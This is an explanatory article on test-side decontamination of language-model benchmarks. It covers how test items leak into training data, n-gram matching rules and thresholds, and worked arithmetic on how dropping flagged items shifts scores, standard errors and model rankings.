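# Removing Leaked Test Items Before Measuring a Baseline: Practice, Costs and Pitfalls

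## What it means to clean a test set, and why it comes before the baseline

Test-side removal means searching a language model's training data for the questions that will be used to test it, and dropping from the test every question that turns up. Most researchers call this decontamination, but they also use that word for the reverse, deleting the matching text from the training data. Both are done because language models learn from so much text that it often includes the questions used to test them.

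In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, much of it from the web. Four of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, learned from 22 trillion tokens each. Developers then test what the model can do by running it on a test set, or benchmark, which is a fixed collection of items, usually questions with reference answers. The score measures ability only if the items are new to the model. Contamination is the presence of test items, or parts of them, in the training data, and inflation is the part of a score that comes from the model having seen them.

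Accuracy, the commonest score, is the share of items a model answers correctly: 720 right answers out of 1,000 make 72%. A sentence has many good translations, so translation researchers often use BLEU instead, a score from 0 to 100 for how far a machine translation overlaps with a reference translation. It rests on n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, p_n is the share of the machine's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and

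BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 for output at least as long as the reference and smaller for shorter output. An exact copy of the reference scores 100. The counts run over the whole test set, so a single sentence has no fixed share in a BLEU score, whereas each of 1,000 items is worth exactly 0.1 points of accuracy.

A baseline is the score of the reference model that researchers compare with a changed model or a rival. If a team adds textbooks to the training data and accuracy rises from 72% to 75%, the baseline is 72%, and any error in it changes the claimed gain by the same amount.

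### How test items get into the training data

Suppose an arithmetic test contains this invented item: "A ferry leaves Port Ellis at 7:40 in the morning and reaches Marram Island 95 minutes later. It waits there for 25 minutes and then sails back at the same speed. At what time does it return to Port Ellis?" The answer is 11:15. A tutor copies the question and answer onto a homework page, and a crawler (a program that collects web pages in bulk) saves it. A model trained on that page can then produce 11:15 from memory, without doing the arithmetic.

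Real cases look similar. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a search engine for very large text collections. It shows an accounting question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, next to a web page with the same wording, the same four options and the line "Ans: A". Other items appeared in blog posts and papers that cite them as examples, and in online quizzes that borrow from a test.

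Many tests are made from text that was already on the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of a web corpus called C4, gives as examples IMDB film reviews and news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. *Gaperon* (2025) raises the same suspicion about passages from the how-to site WikiHow. Keeping such a test private may not help. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe a private test of clinical genomics whose items come from published case reports. Nobody leaked the test, but the reports are in ordinary web crawls.

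Researchers also upload finished tests, for instance to the code-sharing site GitHub. In 2021, the C4 audit found no case where this had leaked questions together with their answers. But *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that new tests now spread quickly across repositories, forums and derivative datasets, and that some public training datasets include a test's items.

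Test questions can also leak through synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training. Synthetic data makes up roughly 10 trillion of the *K2-Horizon* tokens. A generator that starts from test problems passes them on, and they can appear as paraphrases or translations as well as word for word. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia checked its post-training data (used in the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks) against 30 benchmarks. The check removed 20,671 training samples, which matched 1,808 of the test questions (6.0%). *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) points out that evaluation can leak questions too, because a researcher who sends them to a company's closed model may be giving the company training data for its next one.

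Some leaked questions appear without their answers. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of about 17 terabytes, *Infini-gram mini* found the question and answer together, in the test's format, for 82.6% of the heavily matched items and the question alone for 10.9%. In a raw web crawl from January 2025, the figures were 58% and 30.2%. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as a leak that gives a signal for the correct answer, so it would generally not count the question alone. The broader definition, which does count it, suits test-side removal better because a search for the ferry question finds the tutor's page whether or not the answer, 11:15, appears below it.

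### Dropping items, deleting text, or writing a new test

Test-side removal takes leaked items out of the test and leaves the training data unchanged. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), for example, started with 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails to test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Of these, 196 overlapped with the training data, 185 of them exactly, so the published results cover the other 804.

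Training-side removal keeps the whole test and deletes matching text from the training data, before training or before a retraining. The K2 Team deleted 88,625 documents this way. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, concentrated on a late stage of training, because earlier results suggested that memorization is strongest near the end. In the ferry case, test-side removal deletes the question from the test, and training-side removal deletes the tutor's page from the corpus. Only someone who controls the training can do training-side removal, and once training is over it requires another run. Test-side removal requires a searchable copy of the training data but no retraining. However, the model has still seen the leaked items, and the test no longer matches the one used in other publications. A team with enough computing power can do both, as in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training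 Data* (2026), which re-scores models without the overlapping items and also retrains them on a corpus without the overlapping text.

Writing a new test removes the need to search for leaked items, but only for a while. Jacovi and colleagues called this an expensive "cat-and-mouse game", because the next model may have seen the items. The search results in *Infini-gram mini* support this. GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, had no heavily matched items in corpora that end in 2020 and 2022, but 0.89% of its items were heavily matched in the crawl from January 2025 and 2.01% in another crawl from the same year. Keeping the new items private helps against leaks of the items themselves but, as Angulo and colleagues stress, not against leaks of their source material. A new test also can't correct a baseline measured on an old one, and most published scores are on old tests.

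### The steps in order

The work begins with building an index, a data structure that lets a program search the corpus for any string of characters without rereading all of it. This step takes the most computation. *Infini-gram mini* indexed 45.6 terabytes of text in the equivalent of about 50 days on one large server, with the work split across several machines. The finished index takes up 44% as much space as the text.

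Then comes the search, item by item. *Infini-gram mini* cuts each question into fragments of 50 characters, starting a new fragment at every word, and looks up each one. The ferry question yields 30 fragments. Its contamination score is the share of them that occur anywhere in the corpus:

contamination score = fragments found ÷ fragments searched

If the tutor copied the whole question, all 30 fragments match and the score is 1. If the tutor kept the first two sentences and ended with "When is it back in port?", 22 of the 30 fragments still match and the score is 0.73.

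*Infini-gram mini* uses two thresholds to classify items by score. Items below 0.2 are clean, items at 0.8 or above are dirty, and the rest are suspicious. The exact copy therefore counts as dirty and the reworded one only as suspicious, although both pages give away the answer. By this rule, 27.7% of a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions were dirty in DCLM-baseline. The rule can also wrongly flag items, especially short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a test of common sense, matched unrelated dialogue. Other teams use different fragments and thresholds.

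The researchers flag the items above the threshold, drop them, keep the rest as the clean subset, and only then measure the baseline. A careful publication reports the score on the whole test and the score on the clean subset, along with the number of flagged items and the matching rule. Readers need the whole-test score to compare the model with others, and the clean score to judge how far to trust that comparison. The difference between the two scores, called the full-minus-clean gap, is a first hint of inflation.

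Developers of large models have run such searches for years, usually after training. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) gathered 566 entries recording whether particular tests had been found in particular corpora and models. But when Angulo and colleagues had outside readers go through 38 model reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations, only 5% fully stated what their writers had done about leaked test items.

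### Why the baseline has to wait

To measure the effect of a leak, researchers can train a baseline model, train a second model on the same data plus the test items, and take the difference in score. If the tutor's page was already in the shared data, both models may answer 11:15 from memory. The item then adds nothing to the difference, even though a leak explains both correct answers. If b is the inflation already in the baseline and i is the inflation after the deliberate leak, researchers want to know i, but the experiment measures i − b.

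In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, a study of translation, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) first searched their training data for test items and dropped about a tenth of the test set. They then trained and measured the baseline before inserting any test items. They note that earlier experiments usually omit the initial cleaning.

A team that has saved the model's answer to every item can drop the flagged ones a year later and get the same clean score, but by then the inflated baseline may have influenced its decisions. Developers use test scores during training to decide which version of a model to keep, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* warns that contamination can therefore leave them with a worse final model. Someone who already knows the scores may also be tempted to choose the threshold for flagging items that makes the model look best.

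Using a model that someone else trained does not avoid the problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models (models fresh from pre-training) by giving them a test question and letting them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other items from the same tests. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, including the reference solutions; DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When every reproduced item was marked wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, taking it from first place among the four to last. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points. Marking items wrong is harsher than dropping them, because the model might have solved some of them unaided. Still, a team that builds on ERNIE and uses its published score as the baseline does not know how much of that score comes from recall.

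### Reporting ability and measuring the leak

Researchers can use a clean baseline to report what a model can do or to test how leaks affect scores, and the two uses have different requirements for the baseline.

If a score is meant to report ability, the items left after cleaning must still represent the whole test. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as part true performance and part contamination, and shows that dropping the leaked items recovers the true part only if leakage is unrelated to difficulty. If the hard items leaked, the remaining test is easier and the clean score is too high. In their simulations of that case, the researchers had to estimate how the model would have answered the dropped items without the leak.

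An experiment on leaks can use an unrepresentative set of items, but it must compare how the model does on the same items with and without exposure. A search of the training data cannot provide that comparison, because a model may have seen an item and gained nothing from it. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) separates exposure from its effect using 2,048 new tasks, each of which depends on a private fact that nobody could work out from the question. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model on the facts for different halves of the tasks, so that for every task one copy had seen the fact and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task.

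Experiments with existing tests have to create that clean side by searching the training data for matching text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models whose training data differed only in the texts inserted for one of them. Before training, they deleted 7,540 documents that matched those texts, fewer than 0.002% of the total, and gave up on short texts that produced too many accidental matches.

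Search mistakes also affect the two kinds of study differently. If the search misses the tutor's page, a report on ability overstates the model's ability, while an experiment on leaks understates the leak's effect. If the search wrongly flags the ferry question, the experiment loses the same item from both sides of the comparison. In a report on ability, enough false alarms among the easy or the hard questions will shift the score.

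## What removing a tenth of the items does to a score: the arithmetic

How far a score moves when researchers drop the flagged items depends on the share they drop and on how much better the model does on those items than on the rest. Let r be the share of flagged items, F the model's score on them and C its score on the clean items. The score on the whole test is a weighted average of the two:

full score = r × F + (1 − r) × C

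Subtracting C from both sides gives the full-minus-clean gap:

gap = r × (F − C)

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and a search flags 100 of them. The model answers 90 of the flagged items correctly (90%) and 630 of the 900 clean ones (70%). Its full score is 720 out of 1,000, or 72%, and its clean score is 70%. Removing the flagged items lowers the score by 2 points, a tenth of the 20-point difference between the two groups.

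Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) call this gap the estimated performance gain in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, a comparison of matching rules. They prefer it to the difference F − C because it depends on how many items a search flags. When a search flags only two items out of 1,000, even a large difference barely changes the score.

If 100 items are removed from a 1,000-item test, a score of 72% can fall by at most 3.1 points. That happens if the model answered all 100 correctly, which leaves 620 right answers out of 900, or 68.9%. The score can rise by as much as 8 points, to 80%, if the model got all 100 wrong.

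The research organisation Epoch AI runs *SWE-bench Verified*, a test of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, but leaves out 16 of them (3.2%) because they don't run reliably on its machines. The arithmetic would be the same if they had leaked. Even a model that solved every other task and none of the 16 would gain only 3.2 points from leaving them out. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini would go from 59.9% to 59.8%.

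Dividing a published gap by the share of flagged items also gives F − C. In a table of earlier results, Singh and colleagues list gaps of 1 to 1.8 points for Meta's smallest Llama 2 model, on tests with 8 to 11% of items flagged. The model therefore scored roughly 10 to 20 points higher on the flagged items than on the clean ones.

### Memorised items and easy items

A 2-point gap is 2 points of inflation only if the model would have scored 70% on the flagged items without having seen them. Call that unobserved score F₀. The gap then has two parts:

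gap = r × (F − F₀) + r × (F₀ − C)

The part with F − F₀ is inflation, and the part with F₀ − C is a difference in difficulty. Comparing the full and clean scores reveals only their sum. The same test could produce any of these results:

| Flagged items | F₀ (without the leak) | F (observed) | C | Gap | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked, as hard as the rest | 70% | 90% | 70% | 2 points | 2 points |
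| Not memorised, but easier | 90% | 90% | 70% | 2 points | 0 |
| Leaked, and harder than the rest | 50% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 2 points |

If the flagged items are easier than the rest, the model can give the same 720 right answers and show the same gap without having memorised anything. Dropping those items then makes the test harder without removing any inflation. If the leaked items are harder than the rest, the leak can add 2 points to the full score and leave no gap, so a gap of zero doesn't prove that a leak had no effect.

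Flagged items may be easier than the rest. In *Excess Separability*, a study of detecting contamination from a model's internal activations, Braun (2026) considers it plausible that easy items are shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online. Singh and colleagues admit a related weakness in their method. It favours the matching rules that produce the clearest gaps, so someone who tries enough unsuitable rules may end up with one that picks out easy items.

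One way to estimate F₀ is to give the same items to a reference model that cannot have memorised them, for example because its training ended before the test was published. If that model also does better on the flagged items, at least part of the gap is probably there because those items are easier. The size of the reference model's gap doesn't carry over directly to the model being tested, because a weak model may score 20 points higher on easy items than on hard ones, while a strong model gets nearly all of both right.

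Braun's remedy is to match items by difficulty, measured as the share of a panel of reference models that answers each item correctly. The models in the panel either predate the test or have training data known to be clean. The analyst then compares only groups of items with the same spread of difficulty. Braun designed this method for items ranked by a detector, but it works equally well for items flagged by a text search.

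In the 1,000-item test, suppose the panel sorts the clean items into 450 easy ones, of which the tested model gets 405 right (90%), and 450 hard ones, of which it gets 225 right (50%). If all 100 flagged items are easy, we would expect the model to get 90 of them right at the same accuracy, which matches its actual result. If 50 are easy and 50 are hard, we would expect only 45 + 25 = 70 right answers. Difficulty then can't account for the other 20, and memorisation is the obvious explanation.

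Difficulty labels from the people who wrote the test are a poor substitute for a panel of models. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical work at the US standards agency, found that the writers' labels for GPQA-Diamond, a selection of questions from the science test GPQA, were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models. But a panel works less well as a test ages, because the only models that certainly haven't seen the items are old ones. If those models fail nearly all the hard questions, their results don't show which of those questions are hardest.

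Fresh items avoid that problem. If the model scores 90% on the flagged items and 70% on new ones of the same kind, the leak probably accounts for the 20-point gap. This inference depends on how well the two sets match. Braun's standard is that someone who sees only the text should do no better than chance at guessing which set an item comes from. A random split made before training meets this standard exactly, but only someone who controls the training can arrange one. A set written to match the original can come close. GSM1k, for instance, matches the school mathematics test GSM8K on how many people solve each problem, how many steps it takes and how large the answers are. Questions that are simply newer fail the standard, because topics and vocabulary change over time. Most tests have no suitable matched set, as Braun acknowledges, so a panel is usually more practical.

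### Changes in the mix of topics and languages

Removal can also shift a score by changing the test's mix of subjects. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than the physics or biology questions. In an invented test, a model scores 60% on 500 chemistry items and 84% on 500 physics items, for a full score of 72%. If all 100 flagged items are in chemistry and the model also scores 60% on those, the clean score is (240 + 420) ÷ 900 = 73.3%. The model appears 1.3 points better because the test now contains less chemistry.

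The same thing can happen with languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model testing, uses the example of MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 items. If a search flagged every item in one language, removing them would cut the test by a tenth, and the score would cover only the other nine languages.

This is also a difference in difficulty, but it is easier to correct because researchers know each item's topic or language. They can report a separate score for each topic or language, or weight those scores by their shares of the original test. In the science example, 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 84% gives 72% again.

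### The loss of precision

Even with no leak, a score depends partly on luck. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a draw and the score on the whole pool:

standard error = σ ÷ √n

The standard error of a score is σ/√n, where n is the number of items and σ is the standard deviation of the item scores. If each item is marked right or wrong, σ = √(s × (1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. A score of 72% gives σ = √(0.72 × 0.28) = 0.449, so the standard error is 1.42 percentage points with 1,000 items and 1.50 with 900.

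In general, dropping a share r multiplies the standard error by 1/√(1 − r). For a tenth of the items this is 1/√0.9 = 1.054, a loss of about 5%. Dropping half the items would cost 41%. (The actual clean score of 70% has a slightly larger σ, which brings its standard error to 1.53 points.)

These figures are too small for tests whose questions come in groups. In DROP, a reading test, many questions share one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping in real results, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A search for leaks may also flag every question on a leaked passage, so the number of passages removed matters as well as the number of questions.

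### Whether the gap is larger than chance

The gap has a standard error of its own, and it is much smaller than that of either score. Suppose the flagged and clean items are alike, so that F and C differ only by chance. With N items in the whole test, the flagged group has rN items and the clean group (1 − r)N. For two independent groups, the squared standard errors add up:

SE(F − C)² = σ²/(rN) + σ²/((1 − r)N) = σ²/(r(1 − r)N)

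The gap is r times F − C, so its standard error is r times as large:

SE(gap) = r × σ/√(r(1 − r)N) = σ × √(r/((1 − r)N))

In the example this is 0.449 × √(0.1/900) = 0.0047, or 0.47 points. The observed gap of 2 points is 4.2 times as large, so removing 100 items at random would almost never produce it. A difference in difficulty between the removed and remaining items could still explain it.

Singh and colleagues also use the ratio of the gap to its error when choosing thresholds, but they calculate the error as σ/√n for the clean subset alone. Here that is 1.5 points, so the same 2-point gap is only 1.3 times its error and looks like chance. This formula overstates the error by a factor of 1/√r, which is 3.2 when a tenth of the items are flagged and 1.4 when half are, because the 900 clean items count towards both scores and most of the luck on them cancels out. It would be right for a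 comparison with 900 newly drawn items. The formula is safe as a cautious rule for choosing thresholds, but it would miss many real effects if used to test whether a small leak mattered.

Even with the correct formula, the standard error of the gap is large on short tests. If a search flags 16 of the 164 tasks in HumanEval and the full score is again 72%, the standard error is 1.15 points. The gap would have to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.3 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

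The cancellation also requires both scores to come from the same answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Both kinds of noise stay nearly the same in the two scores if a team drops the flagged items and averages the saved answers again, but rerunning the model on the clean subset adds new prediction noise. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, prediction noise makes up two thirds of the total variance. At that proportion, a new run would raise the standard error of the gap in the 1,000-item test from 0.47 to about 1.7 points, enough to hide a 2-point gap.

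### Why the identity is only approximate for BLEU

For any single n-gram length, BLEU's precision is a weighted average of the precisions on flagged and clean sentences, with r as the flagged sentences' share of the n-grams in the machine's output. The full BLEU score isn't such an average, because it combines the precisions for four lengths and applies a brevity penalty.

Suppose the flagged sentences contribute a tenth of the n-grams at every length and there is no brevity penalty. On the clean sentences, the shares of matching n-grams are 0.60, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.14, so the BLEU score is 28.4. On the flagged sentences, they are 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45, so the score is 59.9. The identity gives a gap of 3.2 points between the full and clean scores. Pooling the counts gives a score of 31.8 on the full set, so the actual gap is 3.4 points.

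The standard-error formula doesn't apply to BLEU either, but researchers can use resampling instead. They can drop a random tenth of the sentences a few thousand times, recalculate BLEU each time, and count how often the gap is as large as the one they found. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for ordinary accuracy scores but accepts it for more complicated measures, and BLEU is one of those.

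### How a clean score can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models take the 1,000-item test, and the same 100 items are flagged for both:

| Model | Flagged items | Clean items | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| B | 90% | 69.0% | 71.1% |

Model A is 0.9 points ahead of Model B on the full test and 1.0 point ahead on the clean items. But if A's developers publish only the clean score and B's developers publish only the full score, readers see 70.0% for A and 71.1% for B and conclude that B is better. Publishing only the clean score makes A look worse than B in this way whenever A's lead on the full test is smaller than the difference between A's full and clean scores.

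More items wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from comparing different tests. Chance adds a separate error. If the two models' results on the 900 clean items were unrelated, A's lead of 1.0 point would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. But models tend to get the same questions wrong, so comparing them item by item is more precise. With a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, which is still too large to settle which model is better. Miller and Wang both recommend this paired comparison, which works only if both models answered the same items. Wang likens comparing scores on different items to comparing two students who sat exams in different years, where the one with the higher mark may just have had the easier paper.

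The same problem has come up with published scores. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported 74.5% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% on 477 of them, leaving out 23 that did not run reliably on its machines. GPT-5 had solved about 357 tasks, so its score out of 500 could be anywhere from about 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on the missing 23. It would have needed to solve about 16 of those to stay ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, so we can't tell from the published scores which model did better.

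### Keeping scores comparable

Testing every model on the same clean subset restores a fair item-by-item comparison and allows the paired analysis. However, a subset that is clean for model A may contain items that leaked into model B's training data.

Dropping every item flagged for at least one model deals with that problem but can shrink the test quickly. If a random tenth of the items is flagged independently for each model, 59% of the test remains with five models and 35% with ten. The test shrinks more slowly when the same items leaked to several models. But each new model can still change the subset, and all the earlier clean scores then have to be recalculated.

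The union also requires searching every model's training data, which outsiders can rarely do. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models. Developers had released the training data for four of them and published their search method and results for another five. For the other 21, they had done neither.

The third remedy is to publish both scores along with a list of the removed items. Readers can then compare models' full scores immediately, and anyone who has saved another model's answers can calculate its score on the same subset. OpenAI published such a list for its 23 omitted tasks, so Anthropic could have re-scored Claude Opus 4.1 on the remaining 477 without running it again. This is the best minimum requirement, because it takes almost no work and other researchers can later use the lists to build a shared subset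 or a union. A clean score still can't be compared with a rival's full score, so a reader without the rival's item-level answers has to rely on the full scores.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network for AI measurement, treats the choice of items as part of the evaluation protocol and says that protocols should support comparisons across models, versions and dates. For a cleaned test, that means reporting the training data searched, the matching rule and threshold, the number of flagged items, both scores, and the standard errors of the scores and of the gap between them. Both scores should be calculated from the same model answers. Where questions come in groups, Miller also asks for the number of groups.

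Singh and colleagues ask for the share of flagged items, the gap and the threshold. A reader who knows that the full score is 72%, the flagged share is a tenth and the gap is 2 points can work out that the model scored 70% on clean items and 90% on flagged ones. To find out whether the flagged items were easy, someone would need the list itself, so that they could give the same 100 items to a model that has never seen them.

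## How an item is judged contaminated, and how well the rules work

A search program usually finds only pieces of a test item in the training data, so researchers need a rule for how many pieces, and of what length, count as contamination. Developers have chosen quite different rules, so two teams that search the same corpus for the same test can differ in how many items they remove and which ones.

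### Five rules applied to one question

The ferry question about Port Ellis has 40 words (counting 7:40 as one) and therefore 33 overlapping runs of eight words, or 8-grams. If the tutor's page has "ninety-five" instead of 95 and ends with "When is it back in port?", it shares two unbroken runs with the question, 14 words before the number and 16 words after it.

Suppose a second corpus contains no copy of the question, only two unrelated pages: a travel diary with the words "It waits there for 25 minutes and then" and a sailing manual with "and then sails back at the same speed". A good rule should treat the two corpora differently.

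| Rule | Reworded copy | Two unrelated pages |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared 8-gram | flagged | flagged |
| Share of words covered by matches | 30/40 = 0.75 | 14/40 = 0.35 |
| Share of 8-grams found | 16/33 = 0.48 | 2/33 = 0.06 |
| Share of words covered, mismatches allowed | 31/40 = 0.78 | 14/40 = 0.35 |
| Longest single match | 16/40 = 0.40 | 8/40 = 0.20 |

Singh and colleagues trace most of these rules to reports on particular models. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged every item that shared even one n-gram with the training data, with n ranging from 8 to 13 depending on the test. This rule can't distinguish a reworded copy of an item from phrases that match by chance. For GPT-4, OpenAI instead checked three random 50-character strings from each item against the training data.

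Counting the words that lie inside matching n-grams separates the two corpora if the threshold is between 0.35 and 0.75. With a threshold of 0, this score flags the same items as the any-match rule.

Google's PaLM team flagged items with more than 70% of their 8-grams in the training data. One changed word can break eight 8-grams, so a small edit can greatly reduce the share that match. The reworded copy is three-quarters verbatim, but only 48% of its 8-grams match, so it passes as clean. Kocyigit and colleagues used the same 70% cut-off in their translation study but applied it to the share of matching tokens, which would flag the copy as contaminated.

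For Llama 2, Meta used a program that finds a short exact match and extends it in both directions, stepping over up to four words that differ. This allowance is called a skip budget. Here "ninety-five" uses up one skip, and the two runs join into a single span of 31 words (the table counts the skipped word as covered). The budget covers only substitutions, so if the tutor had inserted a word, every later word would be out of alignment.

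Singh and colleagues added the longest-match rule, which counts only the longest single run of matching words. The diary and the manual together cover 14 words of the question, but neither covers more than eight. The rule is meant to discount items whose matches are common phrases from many different places.

Computer programs need a different check, because a copied solution may have new variable names. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Riddell and colleagues that converts programs into syntax trees before looking for matching sequences.

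### The settings behind each rule

Many teams normalise the text before searching, for example by converting it to lower case and deleting punctuation, so that trivial differences don't hide a match. For *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open pre-training dataset, the developers also deleted common English words before searching for 13-grams. They ignored exam instructions and other boilerplate, along with any 13-gram that also occurs in a benchmark's own training questions.

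Deleting common words makes each n-gram more distinctive, but it also means each one spans more of the original text. The first 13-gram of the ferry question would then run from "ferry" to "waits", which is 18 words in the original. The reworded copy would share at most nine consecutive remaining words with the question, so a 13-gram search would miss it. If the common words were kept, the same search would find both of the copy's long matching runs.

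The value of n has to suit the length of the items. In *Latxa*, a report on language models for Basque, Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) checked a proficiency test whose median question has four words, too few for an 8-gram search to match. They therefore reported matches at several lengths. In a set of public service exams, 13.6% of the questions shared a run of six words with the training data, 7.1% a run of nine and 0.1% a run of fifteen. These questions often name laws and government offices that also appear elsewhere on the web, and the researchers found no leaked answers when they checked manually.

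For *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team searched for 8-grams, required short items to match more closely than long ones, and gave rare n-grams more weight than common ones. About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches it removed scored 0.95 or higher, so most were not borderline cases.

Another way to use frequency is to set a minimum count, the number of times an n-gram must occur in the training data before it counts as a match. A high minimum makes sense if a model learns little from text it sees once, but it is also more likely to flag stock phrases than a question that leaked on a single page.

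The threshold alone can change the result considerably. *QCBench* (2025), a test of chemistry calculations, kept n at 8 and raised the threshold for approximate matches from 0.5 to 0.9. The number of suspect questions fell from 26 to 13, or from 7.4% of the test to 3.7%.

### Judging a rule by the score

Nobody has a complete list of the test items that leaked into a large corpus, so researchers can't count a rule's mistakes. In November 2024, Singh and colleagues proposed judging each rule by the model's results, using a procedure they call the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM). They consider a rule good if it flags items that raise the model's score, and they measure this by subtracting the score on the unflagged items from the score on the full test.

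They compared four scores: the share of n-grams, the share of tokens, the share of tokens with mismatches allowed, and the longest match. In the study, the any-match rule is a threshold of 0. They tried four values of n from 8 to 20, minimum counts from 1 to 100, and limits on skipped tokens from 0 to 5. Their n-grams are runs of tokens, so an 8-gram often covers only about six English words.

The models, all from 2023, were four sizes of Meta's Llama 1, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three sizes of Pythia, an open model family, from 1.4 to 12 billion. The seven models and 13 benchmarks made 91 model-benchmark pairs. All the models had only been pre-trained, so the results may not apply to models later trained to follow instructions.

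For each pair, the researchers moved the threshold from 1 down to 0 and calculated the gap at every step. They divided each gap by the standard error for the clean subset to get a z-score, and chose the threshold with the highest z-score. If two thresholds give the same gap, the one that flags fewer items gets the higher z-score, because a larger clean subset has a smaller standard error.

The highest of many z-scores tends to be high partly by luck. The overstated error offsets some of this, but does little when most of a test is flagged.

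A single best value can also hide how a rule behaves at other thresholds, so the researchers plotted the gap against the share of items flagged. They read a rising line as a sign that a lower threshold is catching more leaked items, and a falling line as a sign that it is adding false positives.

The arithmetic supports a slightly different reading. Take the 1,000-item test with a full score of 72%, where a strict threshold flags 100 items and leaves a clean score of 70%. A looser threshold flags 200 more:

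| Right answers on the 200 newly flagged items | New clean score | New gap |
|---|---|---|
| 160 (80%) | 67.1% | 4.9 points |
| 140 (70%) | 70.0% | 2.0 points |
| 120 (60%) | 72.9% | −0.9 points |

Wrongly flagged items that are as hard as the rest leave the line flat. It falls only if the model does worse on the newly flagged items than on those still counted as clean. Singh and colleagues saw falling lines on mathematical word problems, where fragments such as "a mosaic with chips of" match by accident, possibly because long problems contain more such fragments and are also harder. Whatever the reason, both difficulty and memorisation affect the shape of the line.

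### What the comparison found

The longest-match rule produced a significant gap in 54 pairs, far more than any other rule. On three of the 13 benchmarks, no rule produced a significant gap, so counts are usually given out of the 70 pairs from the other ten.

| Rule | Pairs with a significant gap (of 70) | MMLU (of 7) | GSM8K, MBPP and MATH (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of n-grams | 37 | 3 | 0 |
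| Share of tokens | 36 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of tokens, mismatches allowed | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Longest match | 54 | 7 | 11 |

These figures use the settings Singh and colleagues found best: n = 8, a minimum count of 1 and a skip budget of 0. With no skips, the "mismatches allowed" score differs from the plain share of tokens mainly because it leaves out normalisation. The small difference between 36 and 33 is therefore weak evidence about whether allowing mismatches helps.

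The advantage of the longest match comes mostly from tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. On HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense, every model showed a gap under all four rules.

For the largest Llama model, the gaps reached 18 points on HumanEval and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and were at least 10 points on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. On eight of the 13 benchmarks, the chosen rules flagged more than half the items on average for the Llama corpus.

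Pythia's gaps were smaller, roughly 2 to 8 points. Its corpus contained fewer matches, and it also gained less per flagged item than the Llama models did. On about half the tests, larger models gained more than smaller ones. Among the Llama models, the smaller ones gained more on HellaSwag, PIQA, COPA and TriviaQA, perhaps because the larger ones already did well on the clean items and had little room to improve.

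Searches for longer n-grams found less contamination. On PIQA, 67.9% of items scored above zero with 8-grams, but only 33.8% did with 10-grams. With n at 10 or more, the gap for the largest Llama model never rose much above 4 points. Raising the minimum count above 1 also tended to miss items that contributed to the gap. Singh and colleagues conclude that earlier developers searched too strictly and so underestimated the effect of leaks.

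A skip budget of five mismatches hardly changed the order of the items from most to least contaminated, although it raised the score of one MATH item by 0.54. On every test, the rank correlation between the orders with and without the budget was at least 0.978, where 1 would mean the same order.

The best thresholds for the longest match were low, between 0.05 and 0.23. They varied much more between tests than between models on the same test, so it is risky to copy a threshold from another benchmark. For GSM8K they were 0.10 to 0.12. At those thresholds, the ferry question counts as contaminated in both invented corpora, because even a chance run of eight words gives it a score of 0.20.

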